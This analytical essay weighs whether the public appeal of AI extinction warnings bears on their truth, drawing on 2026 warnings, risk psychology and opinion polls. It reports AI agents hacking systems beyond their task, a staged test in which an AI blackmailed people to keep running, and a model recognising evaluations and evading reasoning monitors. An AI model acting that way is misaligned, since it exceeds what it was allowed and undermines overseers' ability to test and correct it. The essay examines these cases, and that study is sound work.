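# The public appeal of AI extinction warnings, and whether that appeal bears on their truth

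## What the warnings claim and what "appeal" means

Some people who build artificial intelligence (AI), and many who study it, warn that it could wipe out humanity or permanently end human control over the future. In May 2023, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, both winners of the Turing Award in computer science, joined the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind in signing a one-sentence statement. It begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and lists that risk alongside pandemics and nuclear war (Center for AI Safety, *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*, 2023).

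The warning has since spread from specialist debate into newspapers, opinion polls and politics. People now also argue about its appeal, meaning its power to attract attention, arouse emotion or win belief, apart from the evidence for it. Some critics take this appeal as grounds for suspicion, while some supporters take it as a sign that the public has understood the danger. Judging either inference requires care about what the warning claims and what people mean by appeal.

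An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent, severe disempowerment of humanity. The extinction claim is that advanced AI poses a substantial existential risk. Despite its name, the claim also covers a future in which humanity survives under the permanent rule of machines. Other writers define existential risk differently. The philosopher Toby Ord, whose definition appears in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), includes anything that threatens to destroy "humanity's longterm potential". In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) prefer to use the term mainly for extinction, because the public debate mostly concerns extinction.

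Two people can both accept that AI poses a "substantial" risk of extinction and differ eightyfold about the odds. NDTV Profit's *Sounding the Alarm* (2026) reports that Alex Turner, a former Google DeepMind scientist, puts the chance of extinction or a catastrophic derailment of civilisation at about one in three, a figure he calls intuitive. L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger of the AI company Anthropic gives more than 10 percent for extinction within a decade. AI Impacts, a research group that studies expert opinion on AI, cites medians of 0.4 to 5 percent among groups such as AI researchers and forecasters. These estimates (a person's own is their "p(doom)" in the field's slang) cover somewhat different outcomes and periods, so they aren't exactly comparable.

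### Misuse and loss of control

One of the two main routes from AI to catastrophe is misuse, meaning harm done by people who use AI as a tool. The usual example is a weapon of mass destruction, especially an engineered disease. AI Impacts sets out the reasoning in three steps: some technologies other than AI could threaten humanity, AI will speed up their development, and AI will put them within reach of more people. There is some evidence for the second step. Swoboda and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers used an AI system designed to find medicines to generate thousands of potential chemical warfare agents, some of them possibly deadlier than any known. The argument is weakest in moving from a deadly weapon to human extinction. A technology that could kill everyone may not be feasible soon, even with AI's help, and the ability to build one does not make its use likely.

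Loss of control means that AI systems pursue goals their makers did not intend, and their makers can no longer stop them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. Some writers also include a passive version, in which people hand over so many decisions to machines that oversight becomes impractical, even though the machines do not resist it.

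Most extinction warnings are based on the active version, in which the system works against human oversight. It could do this without hating people. A system with a task may prevent its own shutdown simply because it can't finish the task once it is off. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) rejects the common misconception that such a system would need to be conscious.

The routes rest on different assumptions, so someone can find one convincing and the other absurd. Misuse requires a malicious person but not an AI with aims of its own, while loss of control requires such an AI but no malicious person. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley who takes both seriously, said in an AFP interview carried in Prothom Alo's *Doomsday tech* that misuse is the higher risk over the next year or two.

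### The loss-of-control argument, premise by premise

Condensed from the version that AI Impacts gives, the basic argument runs:

1. People will build highly capable AI systems that pursue goals on their own.
2. The goals of those systems will not match human welfare.
3. The systems will gain the power to achieve their goals.
4. Therefore AI systems will direct the future, in ways that are bad for humanity and possibly fatal to it.

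Longer versions of the warning include developers' motives. The philosopher Leonard Dung, for instance, argues that developers will build dangerous systems because they face a collective action problem, in which each has reasons to go ahead even if all of them would be better off holding back.

The main objection to premise 1 is that AI systems may only look as if they pursue goals. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, reviewed 19 studies of eight properties relevant to loss of control, such as strategic deception and self-preservation. They judged loss of control "weakly plausible", which is their grade for the evidence, not a probability. One of their doubts was whether models that seemed to deceive people strategically were pursuing a goal or matching patterns under artificial prompts.

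That is a fair complaint about the experiments, but I̶t covers only systems available up to mid-2025.

The L.A. Times reports that in the summer of 2026, some 700 AI agents inside OpenAI hacked into another company to solve a problem. The break-in was real whether the agents had goals or only imitated having them. A system that only imitates the pursuit of a goal can do much of the damage of one that has a goal, so the objection is more relevant to how far such behaviour would go than to whether it can do harm.

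**Premise 2.** Supporters argue that it is hard to say exactly what one wants. King Midas asked that everything he touched turn to gold, and his food turned to gold too. Critics reply that modern AI is unlike a poorly worded wish, because it may well learn human values along with everything else. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute, whom Swoboda and colleagues quote, does not believe that a superintelligent system would fail to care that killing all humans is wrong.

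The usual reply is that a system can know what people value without sharing those values, and that a clever one could fake good behaviour in training and seek power later. This is coherent, but it makes good behaviour weak evidence against the premise. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, raised a related worry about extinction predictions in general when she told Scripps News, for *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, that scientific claims have to be falsifiable.

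**Premise 3.** Supporters cite instrumental convergence, the thesis that certain intermediate aims, such as staying in operation and acquiring resources, help with almost any final goal. Many add that an AI able to improve itself could soon far surpass human intelligence. Critics object that intelligence is only one form of power and that the physical world is hard to manipulate. Eric Xing, a machine learning professor who also holds a doctorate in microbiology, compared building a novel virus to assembling Legos without instructions, where one misplaced piece brings down the whole model. He told Scripps News that if it were easy, drug design would be easy too.

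Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project answers that an AI could trick a human into doing the laboratory work. Russell answers more generally that chimpanzees could not list the ways humans might wipe them out. This comparison explains why nobody can name the method, but it is not evidence that a method exists.

Losing control to AI would not necessarily mean human extinction. AI Impacts notes that powerful countries have dominated weaker ones without exterminating them, and that most colonies eventually regained their independence. Pessimists reply that colonisers at least had some use for people. *Why They Disagree* (2025) traces a chain of reasoning to twelve speakers in the debate, which includes the claim that most of the goals an AI might have leave no place for humans.

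### Five things called appeal

A headline saying that the extinction claim "resonates" with the public could mean any of five things: people agree with the claim, they worry about it, they rank it among the most important problems (high salience), they find an argument for it compelling, or hearing an argument changed their belief.

| Sense of appeal | Question | Ines's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | Could AI wipe out humanity one day? | Yes |
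| Worry | How worried are you about that? | Not very |
| Salience | What is the most important problem facing the country? | The cost of housing |
| Being found compelling | Which of these four arguments is the most compelling? | The one about engineered viruses |
| Change in belief | How likely is extinction from AI? (before and after reading) | 10 percent before, 8 percent after |

These answers are consistent. Ines thinks the catastrophe is possible but expects it, if at all, long after her death, whereas her rent is due on the first. She picked the virus argument because it was the best of the four. She had assumed the experts had something stronger, so reading their best argument made her slightly less worried about the odds.

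Both a campaigner and a sceptic could describe Ines truthfully, the campaigner by reporting that she accepts the danger and finds the virus argument the most compelling, and the sceptic by reporting that she isn't worried and that the arguments lowered her estimate. The last two rows are especially easy to confuse. When AI Impacts invited readers to vote on whether they found each of ten arguments compelling, one reader wanted a more quantitative way to respond, because they thought all ten gave cause for concern but on very different scales.

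### Belief, truth and consequences

The extinction claim raises three separate questions: why people believe it, whether it is true, and whether saying it is useful or harmful. People often offer an answer to one as an answer to another.

Some sceptics point out, for example, that OpenAI and Anthropic both expect to sell shares to the public, and that frightening warnings make their products look powerful. If so, that helps explain why the companies issue such warnings, but it doesn't make the three premises any more or less likely to be true.

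The distraction problem, as critics call it, concerns the consequences of the warnings. As Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct the argument from popular articles, talk of extinction feeds hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy discussions, and draws politicians towards future risks, so it distracts from the harm AI does today. They doubt several of these steps. They find no evidence that the warnings caused the investment boom, which the success of ChatGPT explains more simply. Even if every step held, the argument would show only that the warnings distract people, which a true warning can do as easily as a false one. A false warning may also do some good, as when a false fire alarm teaches the people in an office where the exits are.

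### Three terms for reasoning about appeal

The **likelihood ratio** of an observation is its probability if a claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. Suppose a test comes back positive for 90 percent of people with an infection and 9 percent of people without it. A positive result then has a likelihood ratio of 10. By the rule in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003), it multiplies the odds of infection by 10. A ratio of 1 would leave the odds unchanged.

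The **genetic fallacy** is the mistake of judging a belief false merely because of how people came to hold it. Nazi Germany passed the first public smoking ban, and the tobacco industry later used this against bans elsewhere, even though smoking causes cancer regardless of who bans it. The philosopher Maarten Boudry recounts this history in *Why the Genetic Fallacy is Not a Fallacy* (Blog of the APA, 2021).

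A **debunking argument** is an argument that a belief is unjustified because its cause has no connection with its truth. Kahane (2011), in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, gives it two premises: a certain process explains why someone holds the belief, and that process does not track the truth. For example, someone who expects rain tomorrow because a coin came up heads has no good reason to expect it, even though it may well rain.

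The coin example shows that a debunking argument can take away a person's justification for a belief but cannot show that the belief is false. Klement (2002), in *When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?*, makes the point with a magic eight-ball, a toy that answers yes-or-no questions at random and so is right half the time. To infer from a belief's origin that it is false, one would need a source that is wrong more often than chance.

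Boudry thinks that warnings about the genetic fallacy go too far. If a friend says the CIA is tapping his phone, and you then learn that he suffers from persecutory delusions, you rightly stop taking the suspicion seriously. Boudry's view is closer to Klement's than it looks, because the diagnosis only removes the support that the friend's word had seemed to give and is not evidence that the phone is untapped. The probability of a tap returns to what it was before he spoke, which for most people's phones is very low.

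The extinction claim has no such agreed starting point, because its three premises are in dispute. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the claim's best-known proponents, writes in *The Genetic Fallacy* that when technical arguments exist in such cases, they take priority over the psychology of the people who make them.

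## The warnings of 2026 and the fears they address

Four warnings about AI attracted unusual attention in 2026. An entrepreneur wrote a post about jobs in February, and a documentary reached American cinemas in March. In September a researcher publicly resigned from Anthropic, and a few days later the company's chief executive published an essay in favour of slowing down. Only the film and the resignation centred on human extinction, and each of the four warnings offered a different kind of evidence.

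### What each warning asserts

Matt Shumer, who heads a company that makes an AI writing assistant, wrote the February post, *Something Big Is Happening* (2026). It had 65 million views within two days, according to a critical reply, *"Something Big Is Happening" Is Worth Reading, Not Swallowing Whole* (2026). Shumer compares the present to February 2020, when few people had noticed a virus spreading overseas, and tells readers that AI is about to do to their jobs what it has done to his.

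The shorter version published in Fortune, *Something big is happening in AI* (2026), predicts job losses but no deaths. His main evidence is his own working week. He says he describes an app in plain English, leaves the computer for four hours and comes back to finished software, which is usually perfect. He also cites the managing partner of a law firm, who expects AI to do most of his work before long, and a forecast by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that half of entry-level white-collar jobs will disappear within one to five years.

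The working week is good evidence about programming but weaker evidence about law or medicine, because a programmer can run the software to see whether it works, and few other professions have such a quick check. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) similarly complains that Shumer confused skill at writing code with the arrival of an intelligence that has real taste, but it grants that warnings like his could be right.

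In the documentary *The AI Doc: Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist*, co-director Daniel Roher, who was about to become a father, asks researchers and company heads whether this is a good time to have a child. Some tell him there has never been a better time. Sam Altman of OpenAI, who was also expecting a child, says he isn't scared. Silverstein (2026) recalls in *"The AI Doc" Asks the Question No One Wants to Answer* that this line drew something between a laugh and a gasp at the premiere.

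In the film, Tristan Harris, co-founder of the Center for Humane Technology, says he knows people working on AI risk who don't expect their children to reach high school. *AI Doc Sundance Documentary Review* (Tallerico, 2026) opens with this remark, and the trailer uses it too. The remark is weak evidence because it reports what unnamed acquaintances expect without giving their reasons. Another speaker suggests that a superior AI might regard people as people regard ants, which we mostly leave alone until we want to build a freeway. The comparison illustrates indifference, but it isn't evidence that AI systems will be indifferent.

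The film took $1.3 million at the box office, or perhaps 100,000 tickets, so the trailer may well have reached more people than the film.

Jacob Coxon worked on pretraining, the first stage of building a language model, at OpenAI and then Anthropic. On 8 September he resigned in a thread of seven posts on X, which Fortune (2026) reported had passed 150 million views within two days. Coxon writes that AI's developers sincerely think the technology could wipe out humanity before the decade is over, and that executives who sound measured in the press admit in private that they are afraid. He expects superhuman systems that can hack anything and acquire real power. He hopes the companies will coordinate, and thinks that preventing a global race may take a temporary ban on making models more capable.

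Most of the thread is testimony about what other people believe. Coxon was well placed to give it, and Anthropic's head of alignment, whose field is making AI systems behave as their developers intend, publicly called him correct. But the thread contains no explanation of how AI would kill everyone or why it would happen so soon, so readers have to trust that the frightened people have good reasons.

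In an interview for Axios' *Scoop* (2026), Coxon said that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but that he feared the pressure to do so later. This is narrower than the thread's charge that neither company is acting responsibly, unless he meant that joining the race is itself irresponsible, as he seems to have. He also said that he left two months before any of his Anthropic shares vested, though he still held shares in OpenAI. Giving up money is a reason to think him sincere, but it doesn't make his colleagues' forecast more accurate. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) points out that others had given much the same warning before him.

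Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), which followed within the week, gives two reasons for slowing down. The first is that since about the summer AI has increasingly helped to build its own successors, which he thinks has drastically sped up progress. Anthropic had cited the same prospect in June, when it called for a way to slow or pause development (Quartz, 2026). The second is an incident in which a group of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei worries that in 6 to 12 months a similar group could take over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

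Amodei proposes that outside evaluators work inside each company, that companies in democratic countries agree on limits to the pace of progress, and that governments then seek an agreement with authoritarian states. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) reports that Altman and Elon Musk both responded favourably, and notes that Amodei's company was winning the race he proposed to slow.

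This warning has the most detailed mechanism of the four, but the harm it quantifies, hundreds of billions of dollars, is less than one percent of what the world produces in a year and far smaller than extinction. Amodei is also less fatalistic than Coxon. In a sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he says that halting AI development is neither feasible nor desirable. He rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster, because the size of the risk depends on what developers and governments do.

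### Health: engineered disease and harmful chatbots

Two separate fears about health are that someone will use AI to create a disease and that chatbots damage the minds of the people who talk to them.

Engineered disease is the near-term fear most closely related to the extinction claim. Semafor's *AI bioterrorism risk on the rise, warns leading scientist* mentions it as a possible route to extinction that worries both activists and AI researchers. It is also the fear that researchers have studied in a proper experiment.

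*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports an eight-week experiment in the summer of 2025 with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. They worked alone in a real laboratory on tasks that model how a scientist builds a virus from a known genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to use the leading large language models of the day (LLMs, the systems behind chatbots), without the usual safety filters, and 76 to use the internet without AI. Four people in the AI group (5.2 percent) completed the core tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6 percent).

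With so few finishers, the trial could easily have missed a real benefit, and there are signs of one. The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. Pooling all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a range of 0.74 to 2.62, so AI may not have helped at all. AI in mid-2025 probably helped beginners a little, but it did not give them the skills of a virologist.

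That result quickly became dated, however. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) examined the participants' conversations with the models and found that the models had often given wrong advice. The comforting explanation had been that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, the practical skill that no text can teach. Newer models give more accurate advice, so if bad advice was also part of the obstacle, that part is shrinking.

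Written tests had already suggested that the models did better alone than beginners did with their help. On a set of 322 hard troubleshooting questions in virology, leading experts averaged 22 percent on the portions they took, while recent models scored 55 to 61 percent on their own, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. Novices using a model scored only 28 percent. The gap between those last two results is probably a useful guide to how worried to be about engineered disease, since it shows the difference between what a model can do and what an untrained person can do with it.

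The fear about chatbots and mental illness concerns harms that have already been reported. *The AI Doc* includes stories of AI teaching people how to kill themselves, and Tallerico thinks the film gives them too little time. These harms are serious whether or not they have anything to do with extinction, and it is hard to see how they do. A chatbot that talks to millions of people can harm many of them, but each harm happens separately, whereas in an epidemic every victim can infect others.

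### Work: losing a job and being replaceable

Nearly all of Shumer's readers have a job or depend on someone who does, while most will never meet a virologist. His argument goes further than earlier worries about automation. A factory worker who lost their job could retrain for office work, but he says AI is improving at all cognitive work at once, including whatever people might retrain for. This threatens both their income and their sense of being needed.

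He also advises his readers to pay for the best model, spend an hour a day with it and build up some savings. Coxon's thread, by contrast, makes one practical appeal, to researchers at AI companies, and suggests nothing for other readers to do.

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures progress relevant to this fear. It estimates how long tasks would take a skilled person, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. In March 2025 that length was about an hour, mostly on software tasks. In November 2026 METR reported that it was up to 27 hours for public models on a new, harder set of tasks, and was doubling about every 3.6 months. Shumer had cited a doubling time of four to seven months, so if anything he understated the speed.

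The 27-hour figure comes from tasks whose answers a tester can check, and programming is easier to check in this way than most other work. The figure also measures ability, not how many people will lose their jobs. Before replacing workers, an employer needs to trust the system when nobody can easily check it, and someone has to answer for its mistakes. Shumer himself expects delays from heavy regulation and from licensed professions, where a person must sign off the work.

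### Security: weapons, cyberattack and war

Militaries already use AI in war. In a sceptical reply to the September warnings, Salon cites American strikes on Iran and fully autonomous drones in the war between Russia and Ukraine. Newsweek reported in November that an AI-enabled targeting system had helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in Iran within 24 hours. The figure shows how much AI can speed up an attack that people have decided to make, but it isn't evidence about whether machines would choose to start one.

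Some critics think autonomous weapons are the danger that deserves to be called existential. Timnit Gebru, an AI researcher quoted in Salon, gives them as her first example and thinks talk of a machine god draws attention away from them, which is the distraction argument again. She is using "existential" in a looser sense, since autonomous weapons could kill a great many people without threatening humanity's survival.

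Cyberattack is the security fear that the two September texts share. Coxon lists hacking first among the powers of the systems he expects, and Amodei's botnet is a cyberattack with no human attacker, which makes it a problem of control as well as security. An AI that breaks into a bank on a criminal's orders is being misused, whereas if it does so because the break-in happens to help with some unrelated task, its developers have lost control of it, at least for a while. The two break-ins may look the same to the bank, but the distinction matters a good deal for the extinction claim.

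### Control: systems that cannot be stopped

Loss of control is the only one of the four fears in which the AI itself is the adversary. *The AI Doc* presents it through the ants and a well-known story of an AI that resorted to blackmail to keep itself running. The blackmail took place in a staged test, the kind of artificial setting that left Uuk and colleagues unsure whether models pursue goals or match patterns. The agents in Amodei's essay attacked real computers, so that doubt applies less to them.

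Coxon told Axios that models now recognise when someone is testing them, which he called a daily fact of working with them. OpenAI's published tests of GPT-6.2 Astra, a model it released in November, provide outside support for this. The model showed more signs than its predecessor of recognising an evaluation, and in some tests it was better at evading the monitors that read its reasoning. It also took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks, but this is less reassuring than it would ordinarily be, because the model may have recognised the tasks as tests.

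None of this shows that a model has the goal of escaping control. Recognising a test may only require noticing that the situation looks contrived, as participants in psychology experiments often do. But developers rely on such tests to find out whether a model is safe, and the tests become less informative as models become more capable.

### Dread and unfamiliarity

The psychologist Paul Slovic spent much of his career studying why some dangers frighten people more than others that kill far more of them. He and his colleagues asked people to rate dozens of hazards, from bicycles to nuclear weapons, on qualities such as how new each was, how well scientists understood it, and how much control people exposed to it had over the risk. Many of the ratings rose and fell together, and the researchers used a statistical technique called factor analysis to reduce most of them to two dimensions.

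Slovic called the first dimension dread. A hazard scores high on it if people feel they can't control it, if it could kill many at once, and if those who bear the risk are not those who benefit. The second is unfamiliarity, which is high when a hazard is new, its effects are invisible or delayed, and science does not yet understand it well. In *Perception of Risk* (1987), Slovic reports that the public's sense of risk follows both dimensions, but dread matters more. Experts' ratings followed annual deaths much more closely. When four groups ranked 30 activities and technologies by risk, students and members of the League of Women Voters both put nuclear power first, while the experts put it twentieth.

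Applied to the fears in the 2026 warnings, his criteria give roughly the following placings.

| Fear | Dread | Unfamiliarity |
|---|---|---|
| Engineered disease | High: deadly, and anyone could catch it | Medium: epidemics are old, AI's part in them is new |
| Chatbots and mental illness | Medium: it can kill, but one person at a time | High: new, and hidden in private conversations |
| Job loss | Low to medium: not deadly, but hard to control | Low: most people know someone who has lost a job |
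| War | High: many deaths at once | Low, except for autonomous weapons |
| Cyberattack | Low to medium: costly, seldom deadly | Medium: common, but few people understand it |
| Loss of control | High: nobody could stop it | High: it has no precedent |

Loss of control ranks highest on the two dimensions combined. On Slovic's account, it would therefore frighten people whether the evidence for it was good or poor, so their fear does little to show which it is.

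The fear of nuclear power could be checked against the record of deaths, but extinction can have no such record because nobody would be left to compile it. Dread is also not simply a mistake, since one thing that raises it is the capacity to kill very many people at once, which is a fact about the hazard. Slovic thought that the public's idea of risk included legitimate concerns that a count of deaths leaves out.

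Slovic's work also helps explain the reaction to the agent incident, which Amodei says hurt no one and did minimal economic damage. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant had no immediate victims either, yet it transformed the American nuclear industry. Slovic argued that people treat some accidents as signals about accidents still to come. Amodei reads the agent incident this way, which can be rational provided the small accident and the feared large one have the same cause.

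Shumer's post fits the scheme less well. Job loss is near the bottom of the table, yet the post drew 65 million views, which is a lot for a danger that people hardly dread. Perhaps attention depends as much on how directly a danger affects the reader as on how terrible it is. Views are also a poor measure of fear, since people open posts to argue with them too. Polls and experiments are needed to find out what readers believed afterwards.

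Dread can also lead people to act. In *Less Apocalyptic Rhetoric Can Help Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence*, Abrams (2026) describes a man who threw a petrol bomb at Altman's house in April after saying that AI would probably end the human race. She concludes that industry leaders should be open about risks but avoid apocalyptic language. The risk of violence is a good reason to choose words carefully, but it has no bearing on whether the man's belief was true.

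### From a near harm to extinction

A reader who has just lost a job to AI may find Coxon more believable. Whether that is reasonable depends on which part of the extinction claim the job loss supports. The loss-of-control argument has three premises: AI will be capable and have goals, those goals will not match human welfare, and AI will have the power to achieve them.

Job loss supports the first premise, because a system that can do an accountant's work is capable, and one that works for hours without supervision comes close to pursuing a goal on its own. It doesn't support the second premise, and may count slightly against it, because employers replace people with systems that do what the employer wants. It gives some support to the third, since a society that hands its work to machines gives them access to money, records and infrastructure, and may later find that access hard to take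 back.

How much such evidence should change someone's estimate depends on how likely they already thought the first premise was. Suppose a reader gives the first premise a probability of 90 percent, the second 30 percent if the first is true, and the third 30 percent if both are true. The chance that all three hold is 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3, or about 8 percent. If a wave of redundancies makes this reader certain of the first premise, the total rises to 9 percent. The same news would take a reader who agrees about the second and third premises, but had given the first only 20 percent, from just under 2 percent to 9. The figures are invented, but they show why the same evidence can reasonably change a sceptic's estimate much more than that of someone who already accepted the first premise.

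Salon objects that the extinction claim consists of hypotheticals stacked on hypotheticals. This is a fair point, since each added premise can only lower the claim's overall probability. But most of the article's criticism concerns the first premise, on the ground that language models are a souped-up version of a phone's predictive text. METR's figures make that premise the hardest to attack. The second and third are more open to question, and near-term harms differ greatly in how much they bear on those two.

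Engineered disease belongs mainly to the other route, misuse. Evidence that AI helps beginners do laboratory work would support that route directly, but the 2025 trial offers only weak support, and it remains as doubtful as before that a deadly outbreak would kill everyone. Disease also matters to the loss-of-control argument, because a hostile system might use it. AI in war belongs mostly to misuse too, though armies that connect AI to weapons make the third premise easier to satisfy.

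Harmful chatbots offer modest support for the second premise. No company wants its chatbot to encourage a suicide, so when one does, its makers have failed to give it the behaviour they intended. But that failure is very different from a system secretly pursuing a harmful goal of its own for months.

Of the near harms, the agent incidents give the strongest support. The agents did something their developers did not intend, which bears on the second premise, and they gained access to systems that nobody had given them, which bears on the third. The incidents were small in scale, so Amodei imagines a group of agents with greater abilities and a similar degree of misalignment, meaning a mismatch between what the agents pursue and what their makers want. His argument depends mostly on the second half of that assumption. The larger disaster might follow from the smaller one if alignment doesn't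 improve, but it doesn't follow if developers get better at aligning models as fast as the models gain ability.

By his deadline of September 2027, there should be some indication of whether groups of agents can do what he fears. This is only a partial test, because he wrote that they could be capable of it, and that could be true even if the internet still works then.

A near harm can also make extinction less likely. Coxon calls the agent incident a warning shot and thinks it has made agreements between American AI companies more achievable. If he is right, the incident is evidence that the danger is greater than many people had supposed, but it also leads to precautions that reduce the danger. Someone who hears of both the incident and the response could therefore reasonably be less worried than someone who hears only of the incident.

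## What opinion polls measured in September 2026

Public First, a London firm working for the news outlet Politico, questioned 2,064 American adults online between 13 and 15 September, starting five days after Coxon resigned. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that 17 percent thought it almost certain that advanced AI would destroy humanity, 20 percent saw a significant risk and 26 percent a moderate one.

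Those answers add up to 63 percent, the figure most headlines used. Without the people who chose "moderate", the total is 37 percent. Headlines also reworded the question. Politico wrote that 63 percent say AI "could destroy humanity one day", and Common Dreams ran the headline *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity*. But someone who thinks the risk is very low also accepts that AI could destroy humanity, and someone who thinks it is moderate may not be afraid.

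Supporters of both parties gave fairly similar answers about the risk. Among people who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024, 70 percent saw at least a moderate risk, compared with 60 percent of those who voted for Donald Trump. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) reports that 17 percent of each group thought destruction almost certain. The two groups differed more over what to do. Harris voters favoured pausing development by 58 to 28 percent, and Trump voters by 44 to 40. Overall, 48 percent wanted a pause, 31 percent wanted development to continue and 22 percent didn't know.

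Public First also polled more than 2,000 people each in Britain, Canada, France, Germany and Spain. In each of the six countries, between 55 and 65 percent saw at least a moderate risk, according to the Ukrainian article *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026). Americans differed mainly in how many chose "almost certain". In the United States 17 percent did, while the six-country average was 12 percent, so the average for the other five must be about 11. *Η ανησυχία για την AI εξαπλώνεται σε όλο τον κόσμο* (2026), in the Greek newspaper To Pontiki, reports that support for a pause ranged from 45 percent in Germany to 51 percent in Britain. A pause was therefore the more popular choice everywhere, but it had a majority only in Britain.

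Opinion in these six countries is a poor guide to opinion in the rest of the world. In 34 of the 37 countries that Gallup surveyed, more adults felt positive about AI than negative (Chalfant, 2026, *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*). People tended to be more fearful in wealthy countries where many use AI every day, according to Gault (2026), *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway*.

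Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, asked Americans how concerned they were that future AI "could potentially threaten human survival". Thirty-eight percent were very concerned and another 35 percent somewhat concerned, which makes 73 percent in all. But 52 percent worried more about people using AI to harm humanity, while 33 percent worried more about autonomous AI agents. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that in a poll earlier that month, most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and even more worried about people using the models to do harm.

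This order is a little surprising, because loss of control was the main danger in the September warnings and also ranks highest on Slovic's two dimensions. Perhaps a malicious person is easier to picture than a machine with goals. Misuse is also a much wider category, since it includes fraud and fake videos as well as engineered diseases, and neither pollster limited the question to harms that could kill everyone.

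### Concerned, moderate, likely

Other polls on the same subject produced very different numbers. Android Central's *AI can do a lot of things, but is 'kill all humans'* (2025) describes an October 2025 survey of 1,770 adults by Yahoo and the pollster YouGov, in which 53 percent thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would destroy humanity. Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters, completed in early June 2026 for the magazine The Argument, in which 27 percent called human extinction from AI likely. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports that 33 percent saw a "high risk" of extinction in an October 2026 poll by ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos.

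The lowest figures come from the research group Rethink Priorities (2023), which polled 2,444 American adults in April 2023 and adjusted the results to match the population. It estimated that 9 percent of adults thought extinction from AI was at least moderately likely within ten years, and 22 percent within fifty.

| Poll | What people rated | Answers counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | Concern that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival" | Very or somewhat concerned | 73% |
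| Politico, September 2026 | Risk that advanced AI will someday destroy humanity | Almost certain, significant or moderate | 63% |
| Yahoo and YouGov, October 2025 | "AI will destroy humanity" | Very or somewhat likely | 53% |
| ABC News, Washington Post and Ipsos, October 2026 | Risk of human extinction due to the growth of AI | High | 33% |
| The Argument, June 2026 | Humanity going extinct because of AI | Likely | 27% |
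| Rethink Priorities, April 2023 | AI causing human extinction within 50 years | Moderately likely or more | 22% |
| Rethink Priorities, April 2023 | AI causing human extinction within 10 years | Moderately likely or more | 9% |

The Yahoo, Argument and Politico figures probably differ because the polls worded their questions differently. If the figures showed a real trend, fear of extinction would have halved over the winter and then more than doubled over the summer.

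"Concerned" is the vaguest of the words. When YouGov asked in 2023 how concerned people were that AI might end the human race, 46 percent were very or somewhat concerned. Rethink Priorities pointed out that they could have meant that extinction was probable, that it would be terrible if it happened, or that they were anxious about it. Someone who puts the chance at one in a thousand can truthfully be very concerned, as most parents would be about a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing a child. Quinnipiac's phrase "could potentially threaten" is even easier to agree with, because people can see a threat to human survival without expecting extinction.

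Some people may also answer any question about concern based on their general feeling about AI. In March, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an earlier release under the same title, found 38 percent very concerned about AI as a whole. The same share were very concerned about human survival in September. The match may be a coincidence, since the two samples were taken six months apart.

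"Moderate risk" has no agreed size. One person may mean 5 percent and another 40 percent, and a third may call a 1 percent risk moderate because of what is at stake. Fewer people agree when a poll uses a stronger word. In October, 33 percent saw a "high" risk, close to the 37 percent who chose Politico's top two answers.

In the Yahoo survey, 61 percent of respondents called it somewhat or very likely that AI would never surpass human intelligence, and 63 percent said the same of AI becoming so intellectually advanced that humans could no longer control it. Those shares add up to 124 percent, so at least 24 percent must have called both outcomes likely. An AI less intelligent than people might escape their control, but hardly by being too intellectually advanced. These respondents may take "somewhat likely" to mean "quite possible" rather than a chance of more than half, or they may tend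 to agree with any statement in a survey.

Poll results also depend on the time period in the question. Rethink Priorities' figure more than doubled when the period grew from ten years to fifty, and Politico's "someday" has no limit. Someone who expects AI to destroy humanity in 2400 would count among Politico's 63 percent but has little in common with Coxon, who fears it will happen before the decade ends.

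The same problem affects questions about policy. Politico asked respondents to choose between a pause and continued development, and 48 percent chose the pause. Quinnipiac offered four options, and 30 percent wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, while 47 percent wanted them to slow down. Some respondents who chose Politico's pause would probably have preferred a slowdown if Politico had offered it.

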